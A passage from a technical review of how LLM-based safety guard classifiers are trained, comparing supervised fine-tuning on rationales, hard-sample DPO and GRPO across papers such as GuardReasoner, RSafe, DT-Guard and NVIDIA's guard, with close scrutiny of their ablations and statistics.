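Sreedhar and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as their main base model and fine-tuned it on either WildGuardMix or Aegis 2.0, with rationales from DeepSeek-R1. They changed one part of the recipe at a time, varying the number of examples, the length of the rationales and whether the guard wrote rationales at all. The standard schedule was 5 epochs with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 1e-6, one-fiftieth of GuardReasoner's.

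They tested harm detection on five sets of prompts and four sets of responses, and custom policies on DynaGuardrail and CoSApien. Each guard answered every item four times, and they report the average score on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation across the four runs was typically below 0.005 for harm detection but about 0.02 for the much smaller CoSApien. These figures measure only the randomness in a guard's answers, and retraining the same guard could add more variation.

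The guard's prompt includes a taxonomy, which a developer can replace with a different set of rules. Within each training dataset, however, the taxonomy never changed. The custom-policy results therefore measure how well the guard handles a change that its training data didn't include.

#### How many examples the guard needs

Sreedhar and colleagues found that 5,000 examples from WildGuardMix were enough to match the full training set on harm detection. They ran one guard on 500 examples for 50 epochs, and in a separate sampling test they trained guards on four random subsets of each size. The number of weight updates in this table follows from the batch size and the number of epochs:

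| Examples | Epochs | Updates (approx.) | Harm detection F1 | Custom-policy F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 80 | 0.746 | – |
| 1,000 | 5 | 160 | 0.780 | – |
| 2,500 | 5 | 390 | 0.828 | – |
| 500 | 50 | 780 | 0.828 | 0.864 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 780 | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| All (about 87,000) | 5 | 13,600 | 0.841 | 0.878 |

Too few updates, rather than too little data, explain most of the guard's low score after five epochs on 500 examples. It gets only about 80 small updates, and its F1 of 0.746 is lower than the 0.774 of the Llama model before any fine-tuning. Training for fifty epochs gives it about 780 updates, as many as five epochs on 5,000 examples would, and raises its F1 to 0.828.

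With the number of updates fixed at 780, training on ten times as many different examples raised F1 by 0.014. New examples help, but much less than the sampling test alone would suggest. Beyond 5,000 examples, both the data and the number of updates grew about 17-fold, but harm detection did not improve.

The custom-policy scores rose slightly with more data, from 0.864 to 0.878, but repeated answers varied by about as much. The untuned Llama model scored 0.788, so training on even 500 examples with a fixed taxonomy clearly helped. Much of that gain came from DynaGuardrail, whose policies overlap with the harms in the training data, as the researchers note. On CoSApien, where policies can contradict the usual harm categories, the score rose from 0.822 for the untuned model to 0.860 for the 500-example guard.

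Liu and colleagues also report that more data helps. Their 8B guard's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 77.8 with 100,358 examples to 80.4 with all 127,544. But each smaller set is exactly the size of the full dataset with one source removed, so the comparison is partly a test of which source was missing. The smallest set, which lacks BeaverTails, accounts for nearly all of the difference. Removing Aegis or ToxicChat instead left F1 within about 0.2 points of the full result.

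#### How long the rationale should be

DeepSeek-R1's original rationales averaged 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens. Sreedhar and colleagues had R1 shorten them to between one and ten sentences, then trained a guard on each version. The one-sentence rationales averaged about 15 tokens and cut the extra time per query, relative to a guard that writes no rationale, from 171% to 35%.

| Base model and training data | Rationale | Harm detection | DynaGuardrail | CoSApien | Custom-policy average |
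|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, WildGuardMix | Full | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| Llama 8B, WildGuardMix | One sentence | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.854 |
| Llama 8B, Aegis 2.0 | Full | 0.846 | 0.872 | 0.848 | 0.861 |
| Llama 8B, Aegis 2.0 | One sentence | 0.836 | 0.877 | 0.810 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-3-4B, WildGuardMix | Full | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.837 | 0.834 |
| Gemma-3-4B, WildGuardMix | One sentence | 0.832 | 0.866 | 0.819 | 0.840 |

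For the Llama guard trained on WildGuardMix, one sentence of reasoning was enough for harm detection but not for custom policies. The entire decline came from CoSApien, and it was largest for the game developer's policy, where F1 fell from 0.865 to 0.765. There are so few prompts per policy that a few changed verdicts could explain that drop. Still, the pattern makes sense, because naming a familiar harm takes less space than working through what a policy permits, what it forbids and which applies.

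The researchers write that the one-sentence version of Gemma-3-4B does slightly worse on custom policies, but in their own averages it does slightly better, at 0.840 against 0.834 for the version with full rationales. The reversal comes from DynaGuardrail, where the guard with full rationales scored only 0.745 on the ban on tax advice and 0.776 on the ban on financial advice, compared with 0.874 and 0.823 for a label-only Gemma guard. On CoSApien, full rationales were still ahead.

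Longer rationales therefore did better on CoSApien in all three comparisons but showed no such advantage on DynaGuardrail. The Gemma difference on CoSApien is within the usual variation, so most of the evidence comes from the two Llama results. NVIDIA's released Nemotron guard combines a Gemma-3-4B base with one-sentence rationales. If the short rationales hurt its performance, they seem most likely to do so on policies that permit what a guard normally flags, and an average over both tests would not show the loss.

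Shortening the rationale also gives the verdict more weight in the training loss. A verdict of about 17 tokens makes up about 5% of the output after a 300-token rationale and over half after a 15-token one. This extra weight may have helped the guards trained on one-sentence rationales keep up on harm detection, even though they had less reasoning to learn from. Separating the two effects would require training on short and long rationales while holding the verdict's share of the loss constant.

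### The same training with many policies

AdaGuard shows how much supervised fine-tuning on varied policies can improve a guard. Feng and colleagues started the 8B version from Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which had missed nearly every violation in DynaBench. They fine-tuned it on the 10,939 training examples of AdaptiveSafety, using the weighted loss above. Before any reinforcement learning, its F1 on DynaBench rose from 4.4 to 74.5 and its accuracy from 52% to 75%, although DynaBench was not part of the training data. Some of the gain must come from the new output format, because Qwen3Guard kept classifying by its own harm categories even when given a policy. But a format change alone would not let the guard recognize which conversations break an unfamiliar rule.

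Gains are smaller when the starting model can already apply a written policy. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard: Enhancing Safety and Policy Compliance with Reasoning-Enabled LLM-As-A-Judge Guardrails*, describe an unrelated guard from Capital One, also called AdaGuard. They set aside 20 categories of input before writing any policies, so no policy for those categories could enter the training data. On this held-out set, supervised fine-tuning raised F1 from 74.8 to 76.5 for Google's Gemma4-E4B and from 26.8 to 46.3 for NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 4B.

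Both models made these gains while almost never writing a rationale. They were tested in a mode where the guard decides for each policy whether to reason. Fine-tuning reduced the share of cases in which they did so from 22% to 0.4% for one model and from 56% to 0% for the other. In the training data for this mode, only the cases marked as difficult, about 14% of the total, came with a rationale, so the guards learned to go straight to the verdict as most of the examples did.

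## Preference training on hard samples

After R-SFT, a guard that answers the same borderline message several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, may end one rationale in "harmful" and the next in "unharmful". Liu and colleagues used these disagreements as training data for GuardReasoner's second stage, hard sample direct preference optimization (HS-DPO). While R-SFT trains the guard on the teacher's rationales, HS-DPO uses the guard's own and teaches it to prefer those that led to the right verdict.

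### How HS-DPO works

For a single guard, the procedure has five steps:

1. Have the guard answer a training example *k* times at temperature 1.0, a setting that leaves its token probabilities as they are. Each complete answer, with its rationale and verdict, is a rollout.
2. Compare the verdicts with the stored label, and keep the example only if at least one rollout is right and at least one is wrong. These examples are the hard samples.
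3. Pick one right and one wrong rollout at random and make them a pair.
4. Give the pair a weight α, which is higher if more of the rollouts were wrong.
5. Train the guard on the pairs, using a frozen copy of the R-SFT guard as a reference.

Suppose a locked-out user asks a chatbot how to open their front door, and the stored label is "unharmful". Three rollouts include the fact that the user lives there and end in "unharmful". A fourth includes the claim that lock-picking helps burglars and ends in "harmful". HS-DPO pairs the fourth with one of the other three.

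The paper does not report *k*, which affects how many examples qualify. If the guard is right 90% of the time on an example, four rollouts have a 34% chance of including both right and wrong answers, and sixteen have an 81% chance.

The loss is:

L = −E [α log σ(A − B)]

A = β log [P_θ(*R*⁺, *Y*⁺ | *I*, *X*, *S*) / P_ref(*R*⁺, *Y*⁺ | *I*, *X*, *S*)]

B = β log [P_θ(*R*⁻, *Y*⁻ | *I*, *X*, *S*) / P_ref(*R*⁻, *Y*⁻ | *I*, *X*, *S*)]

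- *R*⁺ and *Y*⁺ are the rationale and verdict of the right rollout, and *R*⁻ and *Y*⁻ are those of the wrong one.
- P_ref is the probability under the frozen reference. P_θ, *I*, *X* and *S* mean the same as in the R-SFT loss.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- β controls how strongly the loss holds the guard to the reference. GuardReasoner uses 0.01.

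A measures how much more likely the right rollout has become since R-SFT, and B measures the same for the wrong one. Before the first update, the guard and the reference are identical, so A and B are both 0 and the loss is 0.69 times α. The loss falls as A rises above B. Because β is small, the guard has to change a lot before the loss levels off. For a pair with α = 1, the gap between the two rollouts' log-probabilities has to widen by 100 to bring the loss from 0.69 to 0.31. For rollouts of 260 tokens, that is a rise of about 0.2 per token for the right one and an equal fall for the wrong one.

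The loss depends only on the difference between A and B, so it can fall even when the right rollout becomes less likely. If the log-probability of the right rollout falls by 10 and that of the wrong one falls by 50, A − B is 0.4 and the loss drops to 0.51. The guard is then less likely to write either answer and more likely to write other text, which could be worse than both. To reduce the risk of what they call model collapse, Liu and colleagues kept the R-SFT loss in this stage with a weight of 2. That loss rises whenever good answers become less likely.

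Like a filter that checks only the verdicts of a teacher's rationales, HS-DPO doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from bad reasoning that leads to the correct verdict. If the rationale in the fourth rollout of the front-door example had been that lock-picking is harmless because most locks are cheap, and the verdict had been "unharmful", that rollout could still have become the preferred answer.

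The pairs also go out of date because the team collects them all before training starts. Towards the end, the guard may be learning from mistakes it no longer makes. *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu et al.) extends the approach to models that read images. Its guard still trains on samples selected for difficulty, but with online reinforcement learning, where it keeps producing new answers.

### How much harder examples count

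The weight of a pair is:

α = 1 + Norm(*k*_incorrect − *k*_correct, γ)

Norm rescales the difference between wrong and right rollouts to a range from −γ to γ. With γ at 0.2, every weight is between 0.8 and 1.2.

The paper doesn't give the exact form of Norm. If it is linear and *k* is 4, an example with three wrong rollouts would have a difference of 2 and a weight of 1.2. An example with two wrong rollouts would have a weight of 1.0, and one with a single wrong rollout, like the front-door example, would have a weight of 0.8.

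The hardest pairs therefore count only 1.5 times as much as the easiest. The ablation does not include a guard trained with equal weights, so it is unknown whether the extra weight helps.

### Adding hard samples from other guards

Liu and colleagues also collected hard samples from three additional guards. They trained each one on the WildGuard rationales plus two of the other three source datasets, chosen at random, and merged the resulting hard samples with those of the main guard. They reason that guards trained on different data have different strengths, so together they produce a more varied set.

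The additional guards may also make more realistic mistakes. The main guard has seen every training example three times with the correct answer, so it probably makes fewer mistakes on those examples than on new text. A guard that never trained on ToxicChat would be seeing its examples for the first time. This is a guess, because the paper does not specify which examples the additional guards answered.

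The merged sets contain about 23,000 pairs for the 1B guard, 14,000 for the 3B guard and 15,000 for the 8B guard. As expected, the smallest guard has the most pairs, since it is the least consistent. For the 8B guard, two passes through the pairs in batches of 256 take about 120 weight updates, compared with about 1,000 for R-SFT.

HS-DPO took 5 GPU-hours at 8B, compared with 25 for R-SFT. The 5 GPU-hours can't include the three additional guards, which would need roughly 70 GPU-hours if they used as much compute per example as the main guard. Most of the compute for the ensemble version therefore goes into producing the pairs.

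### What HS-DPO added to GuardReasoner

These are average F1 scores over harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals:

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-SFT | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| HS-DPO, own hard samples | 81.53 | 82.15 | 83.59 |
| HS-DPO, ensemble | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

At 8B, the guard's own hard samples added 0.25 points and the ensemble added another 0.45. The total of 0.70 is about a sixth of the 4.5 points that R-SFT gained over label-only training on WildGuard. The 4.5-point gain is the lower of the two estimates of R-SFT's effect at 8B.

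Liu and colleagues report no standard deviations or repeated training runs, but the paper gives two sets of scores for the finished guards, and they differ slightly. The 1B guard averages 81.98 in the ablation and 81.75 in the main results, and its F1 on harmful responses is 79.78 in one and 79.06 in the other. Scores for what should be the same guard differ by 0.7 points on one task, so a gain of 0.25 on the average is hard to trust.

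The averages also obscure a decline in harm detection at 1B. Moving from the guard's own samples to the ensemble raised F1 on refusals from 86.5 to 89.0, but lowered it on harmful prompts from 78.1 to 77.2 and on harmful responses from 80.0 to 79.8. Refusal detection makes up a third of the average but only 13% of the test items. A developer who wants a small guard to catch harmful prompts would do better with the version trained on its own samples, despite its lower average.

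Still, the three versions rank in the same order at every size. If only noise separated them, the chance of this order would be 1 in 6 at one size and 1 in 216 at all three. HS-DPO probably helps a little on these tests, but the pattern is somewhat less convincing because the team also used the test results to choose the ensemble version as its final guard.

It is less clear that the preference pairs cause the improvement. HS-DPO also gives the guard more supervised training, because its loss includes the R-SFT loss at twice the weight of the preference term. Training a guard with the supervised term alone would separate the two effects, but the ablation doesn't include this.

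### Fine-tuning again on hard samples

The closest thing to that missing comparison comes from NVIDIA, where Sreedhar and colleagues had a trained guard answer each WildGuardMix example four times. It was right all four times on 85% of the examples. They treated examples with two or three right answers as difficult, added extra copies of them to the original training set, and ran a second round of supervised fine-tuning without preference pairs.

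Harm-detection F1 rose to 0.848, from 0.841 for the guard trained once on the full dataset. The researchers describe the gain as 0.5%, slightly less than their table shows. Most of the gain came from responses, where F1 rose from 0.836 to 0.846, compared with 0.846 to 0.849 on prompts.

Unlike the GuardReasoner paper, this study gives some idea of the noise. Guards trained on different random sets of 5,000 examples had a standard deviation of 0.005 in overall F1, so the gain of 0.007 is suggestive at best. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because training on the full dataset instead of 5,000 examples took 17 times as many updates and had not improved harm detection.

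In F1 points, this gain is the same size as HS-DPO's at 8B. Both teams started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but they used different rationales, tests and training settings, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that extra training on hard samples could account for much of HS-DPO's effect. Sreedhar and colleagues did not test DPO on their difficult samples, which they list as a limitation. They tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but it lowered the average score.

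### Why the hardest examples may be mislabelled

The NVIDIA team left out examples with at most one right answer, to separate difficult examples from wrongly labelled ones. HS-DPO, by contrast, gives examples with one right answer the highest weight when *k* = 4 and the weights are linear.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Take 1,000 training examples. On 850 easy ones, the guard matches the label 98% of the time. On 100 hard ones, it matches half the time. The other 50 have the wrong label, and since the guard usually judges them correctly, it matches the wrong label only 10% of the time. With four rollouts per example, the expected result is:

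| Rollouts that match the label | Examples | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 84% |
| 1 | 40 | 37% |
| 2 | 42 | 6% |
| 3 | 89 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 790 | Almost none |

Most of the examples that the guard always fails are mislabelled, although only 5% of the whole set is. HS-DPO drops these examples because it can't form a pair without a rollout that matches the label. But it keeps examples with one matching rollout, and over a third of those are mislabelled in this set. When the label is wrong, the matching rollout is wrong too, and the guard learns to prefer it.

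NVIDIA's rule of two or three matches avoids nearly all of the mislabelled examples but also leaves out about 38 of the 100 hard ones. The real proportions depend on how many training labels are wrong. Nobody has measured that for GuardReasonerTrain, but annotators made enough corrections when they relabelled GuardReasoner's test errors to suggest that the number isn't small.

The guard can also get an example wrong in every rollout because it has never learned to recognise that kind of content, such as a particular style of jailbreak. These are the examples it most needs to learn from, but rollout results alone aren't enough to tell them apart from mislabelled ones.

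### Three treatments for three kinds of example

*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) deals with the labels first and then uses the examples that the guard always fails. The guard, from Ant Group, has 4 billion parameters and gives its final answers without a rationale.

They started with 1.9 million examples from public and other sources and had a large language model, GLM-5.1, judge each one. They kept the example if the verdict matched its original label. Otherwise, GLM-5.1 judged it three more times. If all three verdicts gave the same new label, human experts checked the correction, and the team removed the example if the experts rejected it. If the three verdicts differed, the team labeled the example "borderline". About 1.1 million examples remained, and balancing the categories reduced the set to 811,897.

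After a first round of supervised fine-tuning, the guard answers each training example three times. The number of right answers determines what happens next:

| Right answers out of 3 | Description | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mastered | No further training |
| 0 | Always failed | More supervised fine-tuning, with written reasoning |
| 1 or 2 | Unstable | DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers |

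The argument for this division is that DPO needs a right answer from the guard itself, and the guard never produces one for an always-failed example. For those examples, it needs training on reasoning from an outside source before it can learn to prefer that reasoning. For unstable examples, the guard can already produce the right answer and only needs to do so more reliably. The DPO loss is the same as in HS-DPO but without the weight α. Each distinct wrong answer to an example gets its own pair, so some very unstable examples still have extra influence.

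The ablation adds the two later stages in order. Scores are average F1 over ten sets of prompts and seven sets of responses:

| Training | Prompts | Responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First supervised stage | 85.9 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| + fine-tuning on always-failed examples | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| + DPO on unstable examples | 88.6 | 87.0 | 87.8 |

DPO's gain of 1.4 points is larger than any HS-DPO increment in GuardReasoner, but part of it comes from recovering losses on individual test sets. Fine-tuning on always-failed examples had raised F1 on Sorry-Bench, a collection of requests that a chatbot should refuse, from 70.2 to 81.8, but lowered it from 93.6 to 86.7 on XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, and from 72.3 to 66.0 on ToxicChat. The guard seems to have become quicker to flag content in general, although precision and recall would be needed to confirm this. DPO then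 raised F1 to 92.9 on XSTest and 69.7 on ToxicChat, both still below their scores after the first stage, and to 84.6 on Sorry-Bench.

The 1.8-point difference between the first and last rows is therefore the fairest measure of the hard-sample training as a whole. Liu, Miao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on always-failed examples gives DPO a better starting point, but they did not run DPO directly after the first stage, so the ablation doesn't test this claim. They also did not compare the three-way division with a simpler method that treats all mistakes alike. Repeated training runs would have been useful, given swings of more than 10 points on a single test set, but they report none.

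### Hard samples and custom policies

Of the three teams, only NVIDIA's tested its hard-sample training on custom policies, and it found no improvement. After the second round of fine-tuning, Sreedhar and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.875 on DynaGuardrail and CoSApien, compared with 0.878 for the guard trained once on the full dataset. The single-round guard's average had a standard deviation of 0.013 across repeated answers, so the two scores are indistinguishable. The GuardReasoner and DT-Guard results all come from tests with a single standard of harm. GuardReasoner-8B, which was trained with HS-DPO, scored an F1 of only 22.0 on DynaBench.

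This is about what one would expect, because the rules are fixed here too. The hard samples are texts near the boundary of one idea of harm, and the training data has no pairs in which a different policy reverses the preference.

A developer could run the same algorithm on examples with many policies, but the selection step might then discard the most useful ones, as filtering a teacher's rationales by verdict can. If all *k* rollouts classify the hunting outfitter's permitted question about killing deer as "unsafe", HS-DPO would drop the example, and NVIDIA's rule would set it aside as a possible labelling error. DT-Guard's extra fine-tuning on always-failed examples would keep it if the label survived cleaning, but a model that checks labels against a general idea of harm would probably flag this one as wrong.

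## Reinforcement learning from correct labels

HS-DPO collects its pairs of right and wrong answers before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the guard keeps writing new answers during training, and a fixed rule scores each one. The simplest rule gives a point when the verdict matches the stored label. This rule needs only labelled texts, so a developer who has them could in principle train a guard without rationales from a stronger teacher model.

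### RSafe step by step

*RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model from Alibaba, without supervised fine-tuning first.

Their training data consists of about 10,000 public examples, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts from each source. Most come from datasets that other guards also use, such as ToxicChat, Aegis and BeaverTails. The team added examples from OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests that chatbots tend to refuse.

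The prompt lists 18 categories of unsafe content, such as "Non-violent Crime & Fraud" and "Animal Abuse", without defining them. This list stays the same throughout training. The prompt then instructs the guard to reason step by step inside "think" tags and to put "safe" or "unsafe" in a box at the end.

The guard writes four rollouts for each text, and a program gives each rollout two scores:

- **Format reward (fmt)** is 1 if the rollout contains tagged reasoning followed by a single final answer, and 0 otherwise.
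- **Accuracy reward (acc)** is 1 if the format is right and the verdict matches the stored label, and 0 otherwise.

The total reward is a weighted sum:

ρ = α × fmt + (1 − α) × acc

The paper does not give the value of α, the weight on format.

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). "Policy" in this name is a technical term for the model in training and has nothing to do with written rules. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same text. With *M* rollouts, the advantage of rollout *i* is its reward minus the group's average:

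A_i = ρ_i − (1/*M*) Σⱼ ρⱼ

Training then maximises:

J = E[(1/*M*) Σᵢ A_i log P_θ(*r*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ | *x*)] − β KL(P_θ ‖ P_ref)

The first term makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. KL measures how much the guard's answers differ from those of a frozen reference model, and β sets how large the penalty for that difference is.

Suppose a user asks how to live in an abandoned ski lodge without paying rent or being noticed, and the stored label is "unsafe". With an illustrative α of 0.1, four rollouts might score as follows:

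| Rollout | Format | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Unsafe | 1 | 0.475 |
| 2 | Right | Unsafe | 1 | 0.475 |
| 3 | Right | Safe | 0.1 | −0.425 |
| 4 | No tagged reasoning | Unsafe | 0 | −0.525 |

The average reward is 0.525. The fourth rollout has the right verdict but the lowest advantage, because the guard skipped the tagged reasoning. If α were 0.5, the third rollout's reward would rise to 0.5 and its advantage to −0.125, so training would hardly discourage its wrong verdict.

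Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but RSafe's formula does not. In this example, dividing would give advantages of about 1.0, 1.0, −0.9 and −1.1. The division has a larger effect when one rollout's reward differs from the rest of the group, because it increases that rollout's weight.

If all four rollouts are correct and well formatted, every reward is 1, every advantage is 0, and the guard learns nothing from the text. The advantages are also 0 if all four are well formatted but wrong. GRPO therefore learns about verdicts from the same kind of hard sample as HS-DPO, but it finds these samples during training. Like HS-DPO, it learns nothing from a custom policy that the guard misapplies every time, and it reinforces a bad argument that happens to end in the right verdict.

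### What reinforcement learning added

Zheng and colleagues compared the finished guard with a version without reinforcement learning and a version "without reasoning". These are the F1 scores:

| Test set | Without RL | Without reasoning | RSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.758 | 0.780 | 0.764 |
| Aegis | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.849 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.840 | 0.846 | 0.921 |
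| BeaverTails | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.832 |
| XSTest | 0.374 | 0.474 | 0.816 |
| Unweighted average | 0.696 | 0.715 | 0.818 |

Reinforcement learning helped on every set, although the gain on OpenAI Moderation is tiny. XSTest alone accounts for 60% of the total gain. The paper also gives accuracy, which makes it possible to work out how many harmful items the guard caught. As a share of all items, correct flags equal:

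F1 × error rate / (2 × (1 − F1))

On XSTest, the guard correctly flagged about 7% of all items as harmful both before and after training, but it raised far fewer false alarms, which cut its error rate from 23% to 3%. On BeaverTails, its correct flags rose from about 39% of all items to 46%. Training therefore didn't simply make the guard stricter or more lenient.

The "without reasoning" column is hard to interpret because the paper never defines it. It could be a guard trained with the same reward but no rationale, the untrained model told to answer directly, or the finished guard with its reasoning switched off. The scores are close to those without reinforcement learning, so this version may have learned little or nothing from the labels. That could happen even if it was trained with GRPO, because a model that answers in one word may give the same answer in all four rollouts, which leaves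 no differences in reward to learn from.

The paper also doesn't report results for a model fine-tuned on only the labels of the same 10,000 examples. Without this baseline, the improvement from 0.696 to 0.818 could come mostly from the labels, and ordinary supervised training might have matched it. WildGuard, which learned from labels without rationales, scores 0.930 on XSTest in the same comparison. It had different and much more training data, but its score shows that a guard can do well on that test without reasoning.

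RSafe's efficiency is more impressive. GuardReasoner-8B averages 0.821 on these six sets after training on 127,544 rationales from GPT-4o. RSafe comes within 0.003 of that score with less than a tenth as many examples and no teacher model. Four of the six test sets have a counterpart in RSafe's training data, which probably helped, but GuardReasoner also trained on three of those four sources.

### A different list of categories

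Zheng and colleagues also tested RSafe on the prompts in WildGuardTest, which has no counterpart in RSafe's training data. With its usual 18 categories, RSafe had an F1 of 0.772, the same as Llama Guard. When the researchers replaced these categories with WildGuard's taxonomy, F1 rose to 0.823, with gains on both ordinary prompts (from 0.845 to 0.899) and adversarial ones (from 0.668 to 0.717).

The new list raised F1 by making the guard flag more prompts. The published scores imply that recall rose from about 66% to 76%, while false alarms roughly doubled, from about 30 to 60 out of 940 harmless prompts.

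The researchers present the gain as evidence that RSafe can adapt to categories it did not see in training. Their two examples show that the wording of the category list affects RSafe's verdicts, but neither involves a new kind of rule. In one, a user asks for Superman's home address. With the new list, RSafe calls this a request for private information and flags it. The researchers attribute the flag to a privacy category that they say the usual list lacks, but that list includes "Privacy & PII". In the other, a user asks for quotes denying climate change from a fictional parallel universe. The researchers say the usual list lacks a misinformation category, but it includes "Misinformation & Manipulation".

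The correct labels also stayed the same when the list changed, so a guard could score higher on this test by becoming more sensitive to harm in general. A stricter test would remove the privacy category from the list and check whether the guard then allows requests for private information. There is little reason to expect RSafe to pass that test, because the list never changed during its training.

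### Why GRPO did not help NVIDIA's guard

Sreedhar and colleagues tried GRPO with a similar reward and couldn't beat guards that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's rationales. They searched widely:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Rollouts per example | 4 to 16 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Learning rate | 1e-6 to 1e-5 |
| KL coefficient (β) | 0 to 0.03 |

They also varied the weights on prompt and response verdicts, and penalised missed harm and false alarms differently, because guards trained with reinforcement learning tended to have lower recall on harmful items.

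The best of many runs started from a guard fine-tuned on 5,000 random WildGuardMix examples and continued with GRPO on difficult samples. F1 rose by 1% on responses from JailbreakBench, a set of jailbreak tests, but fell by 1% to 2% on every other task, and the average fell by 1.1 points. The failure is unlikely to be bad luck, because guards trained on different random sets of 5,000 examples had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points and the other runs did no better.

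The two studies' results are compatible because they compare GRPO with different baselines. Zheng and colleagues showed that GRPO improves on an untrained chat model, while NVIDIA's team found that it doesn't improve on a guard with a strong teacher. The second result has several possible explanations.

NVIDIA's guard was already right in all four rollouts on 85% of its training examples, so at most about 19 examples in a random batch of 128 would produce a mix of right and wrong verdicts. This shortage of informative groups would slow ordinary GRPO, but it can't explain the best run, which used difficult samples. If the guard is right 50% to 75% of the time on an example, four rollouts disagree in 68% to 88% of groups.

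The best run seems to have used only difficult samples, so the guard may have become worse at ordinary texts. The team's second round of supervised fine-tuning, on the full training set, raised average F1 slightly, but it also used the teacher's rationales, so the difference may not come from the choice of examples.

**NVIDIA's learning rates may have been too high.** RSafe used a learning rate of 1e-7, a tenth of the lowest rate NVIDIA's team tried. Large updates could easily damage a guard that was already good, but NVIDIA's team did not test this possibility.

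**A strong starting point.** A guard that already agrees with most labels has less to gain. The best evidence for this comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, who trained guards from two base models on the same data. Their guard names the category of harm as well as giving a verdict, and its training data mixes several taxonomies. The table shows the accuracy of the safe or unsafe verdict, averaged over four test sets similar to the training data:

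| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.34 | 83.87 |
| Supervised start only | 81.89 | 82.68 |
| GRPO, reward for the verdict | 85.50 | 84.38 |
| GRPO, rewards for verdict and category | 82.29 | 84.07 |
| Supervised start, then GRPO with both rewards | 85.68 | 86.36 |

GRPO with a reward for the verdict alone raised the weaker model's score by 7.2 points and the stronger model's by 0.5. On four other test sets with unfamiliar categories, the gains were 5.9 and 0.3 points. Before GRPO, the stronger model scored less than two points below the weaker model's final score, which suggests that GRPO mostly brought the weaker model up to a level the stronger one had already nearly reached.

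Qwen3 still had some room to improve, because the full method reached 86.36. Its run with the verdict reward also had other problems, with about 32% of answers mixing English and Chinese and an average answer length of 1,374 words. A strong starting point therefore probably explains part of NVIDIA's result, but researchers should test the learning rate before concluding that GRPO can't improve a distilled guard.

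### Whether to fine-tune first

GRPO can only reinforce answers that the guard already produces. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that, without supervised training, RSafe's base model limits the quality of its reasoning. A short round of supervised fine-tuning, often called a cold start, can teach the guard a way of reasoning before reinforcement learning begins.

To train GSPR, Li and colleagues took 80 examples from each of 19 taxonomies and gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the correct verdict and category for each. Gemini then wrote an explanation that went through the listed categories one by one. After removing answers with the wrong format or labels, the team fine-tuned the guard on the remaining 1,383 examples for two epochs. They then trained it with GRPO on about 49,000 examples, using five rollouts per text.

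Adding a cold start before GRPO, with the same rewards, raised final accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 2.3 points for Qwen3. But Qwen2.5 did almost as well without a cold start when only the verdict was rewarded, scoring 85.50 against 85.68. That difference is negligible with only one training run per version. For this model, the cold start seems to have mattered mainly because the guard also had to name the category. Testing a cold start followed by GRPO with only the verdict reward would help settle this, but the experiment did not include that combination.

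Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, compared starting points more directly. Their guard judges images as well as text. They ran GRPO from three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Starting point | Average length of reasoning after GRPO |
|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 52 tokens |
| Model already trained to reason in general | 66 tokens |
| Base model fine-tuned on 2,000 safety rationales from GPT-4o | 114 tokens |

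None of the three was best across all five tasks. The paper shows the scores only in a chart, so small differences are hard to judge. Yu and colleagues chose the ordinary base model because its reasoning was shorter, with no clear loss of accuracy.

GSPR reports the opposite effect on length. With Qwen2.5, answers averaged 93 words after GRPO alone and 34 after a cold start followed by GRPO. Skipping the cold start therefore does not reliably make answers shorter.

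In GSPR, the cold start made answers more readable. Without it, 15.6% of Qwen3's answers mixed languages after GRPO, even though the format reward required a single language and no repeated phrases. With it, the share was 0.04%. This matters to developers who want to read the rationales, because a reward based on the label is the same whether the argument is clear or garbled.

However, GRPO also seems to have removed much of what the cold start taught. After supervised fine-tuning, which taught the guard to go through the categories one by one, Qwen2.5's answers averaged 291 words. After GRPO, they averaged 34, which is hardly enough to check a long list in writing. Neither reward required the guard to go through each category, and shorter answers evidently earned enough reward without it. This could be a serious loss for custom policies, because an exception in the tenth rule may decide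 the verdict.

### When the stored label is wrong

Rollouts are rewarded for matching the label, even when the label is wrong. Suppose a harmless message is mislabeled "unsafe", and three of four rollouts correctly end in "safe". If α is 0.1 and all four have the right format, the three correct rollouts each have an advantage of −0.225 and the wrong one has an advantage of 0.675. GRPO then reinforces the wrong answer and the reasoning behind it.

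If all four rollouts correctly reject a wrong label, their advantages are 0 and the label does no harm. Wrong labels therefore do damage when the guard is uncertain or occasionally makes the same mistake. With more rollouts per text, at least one is more likely to match a wrong label.

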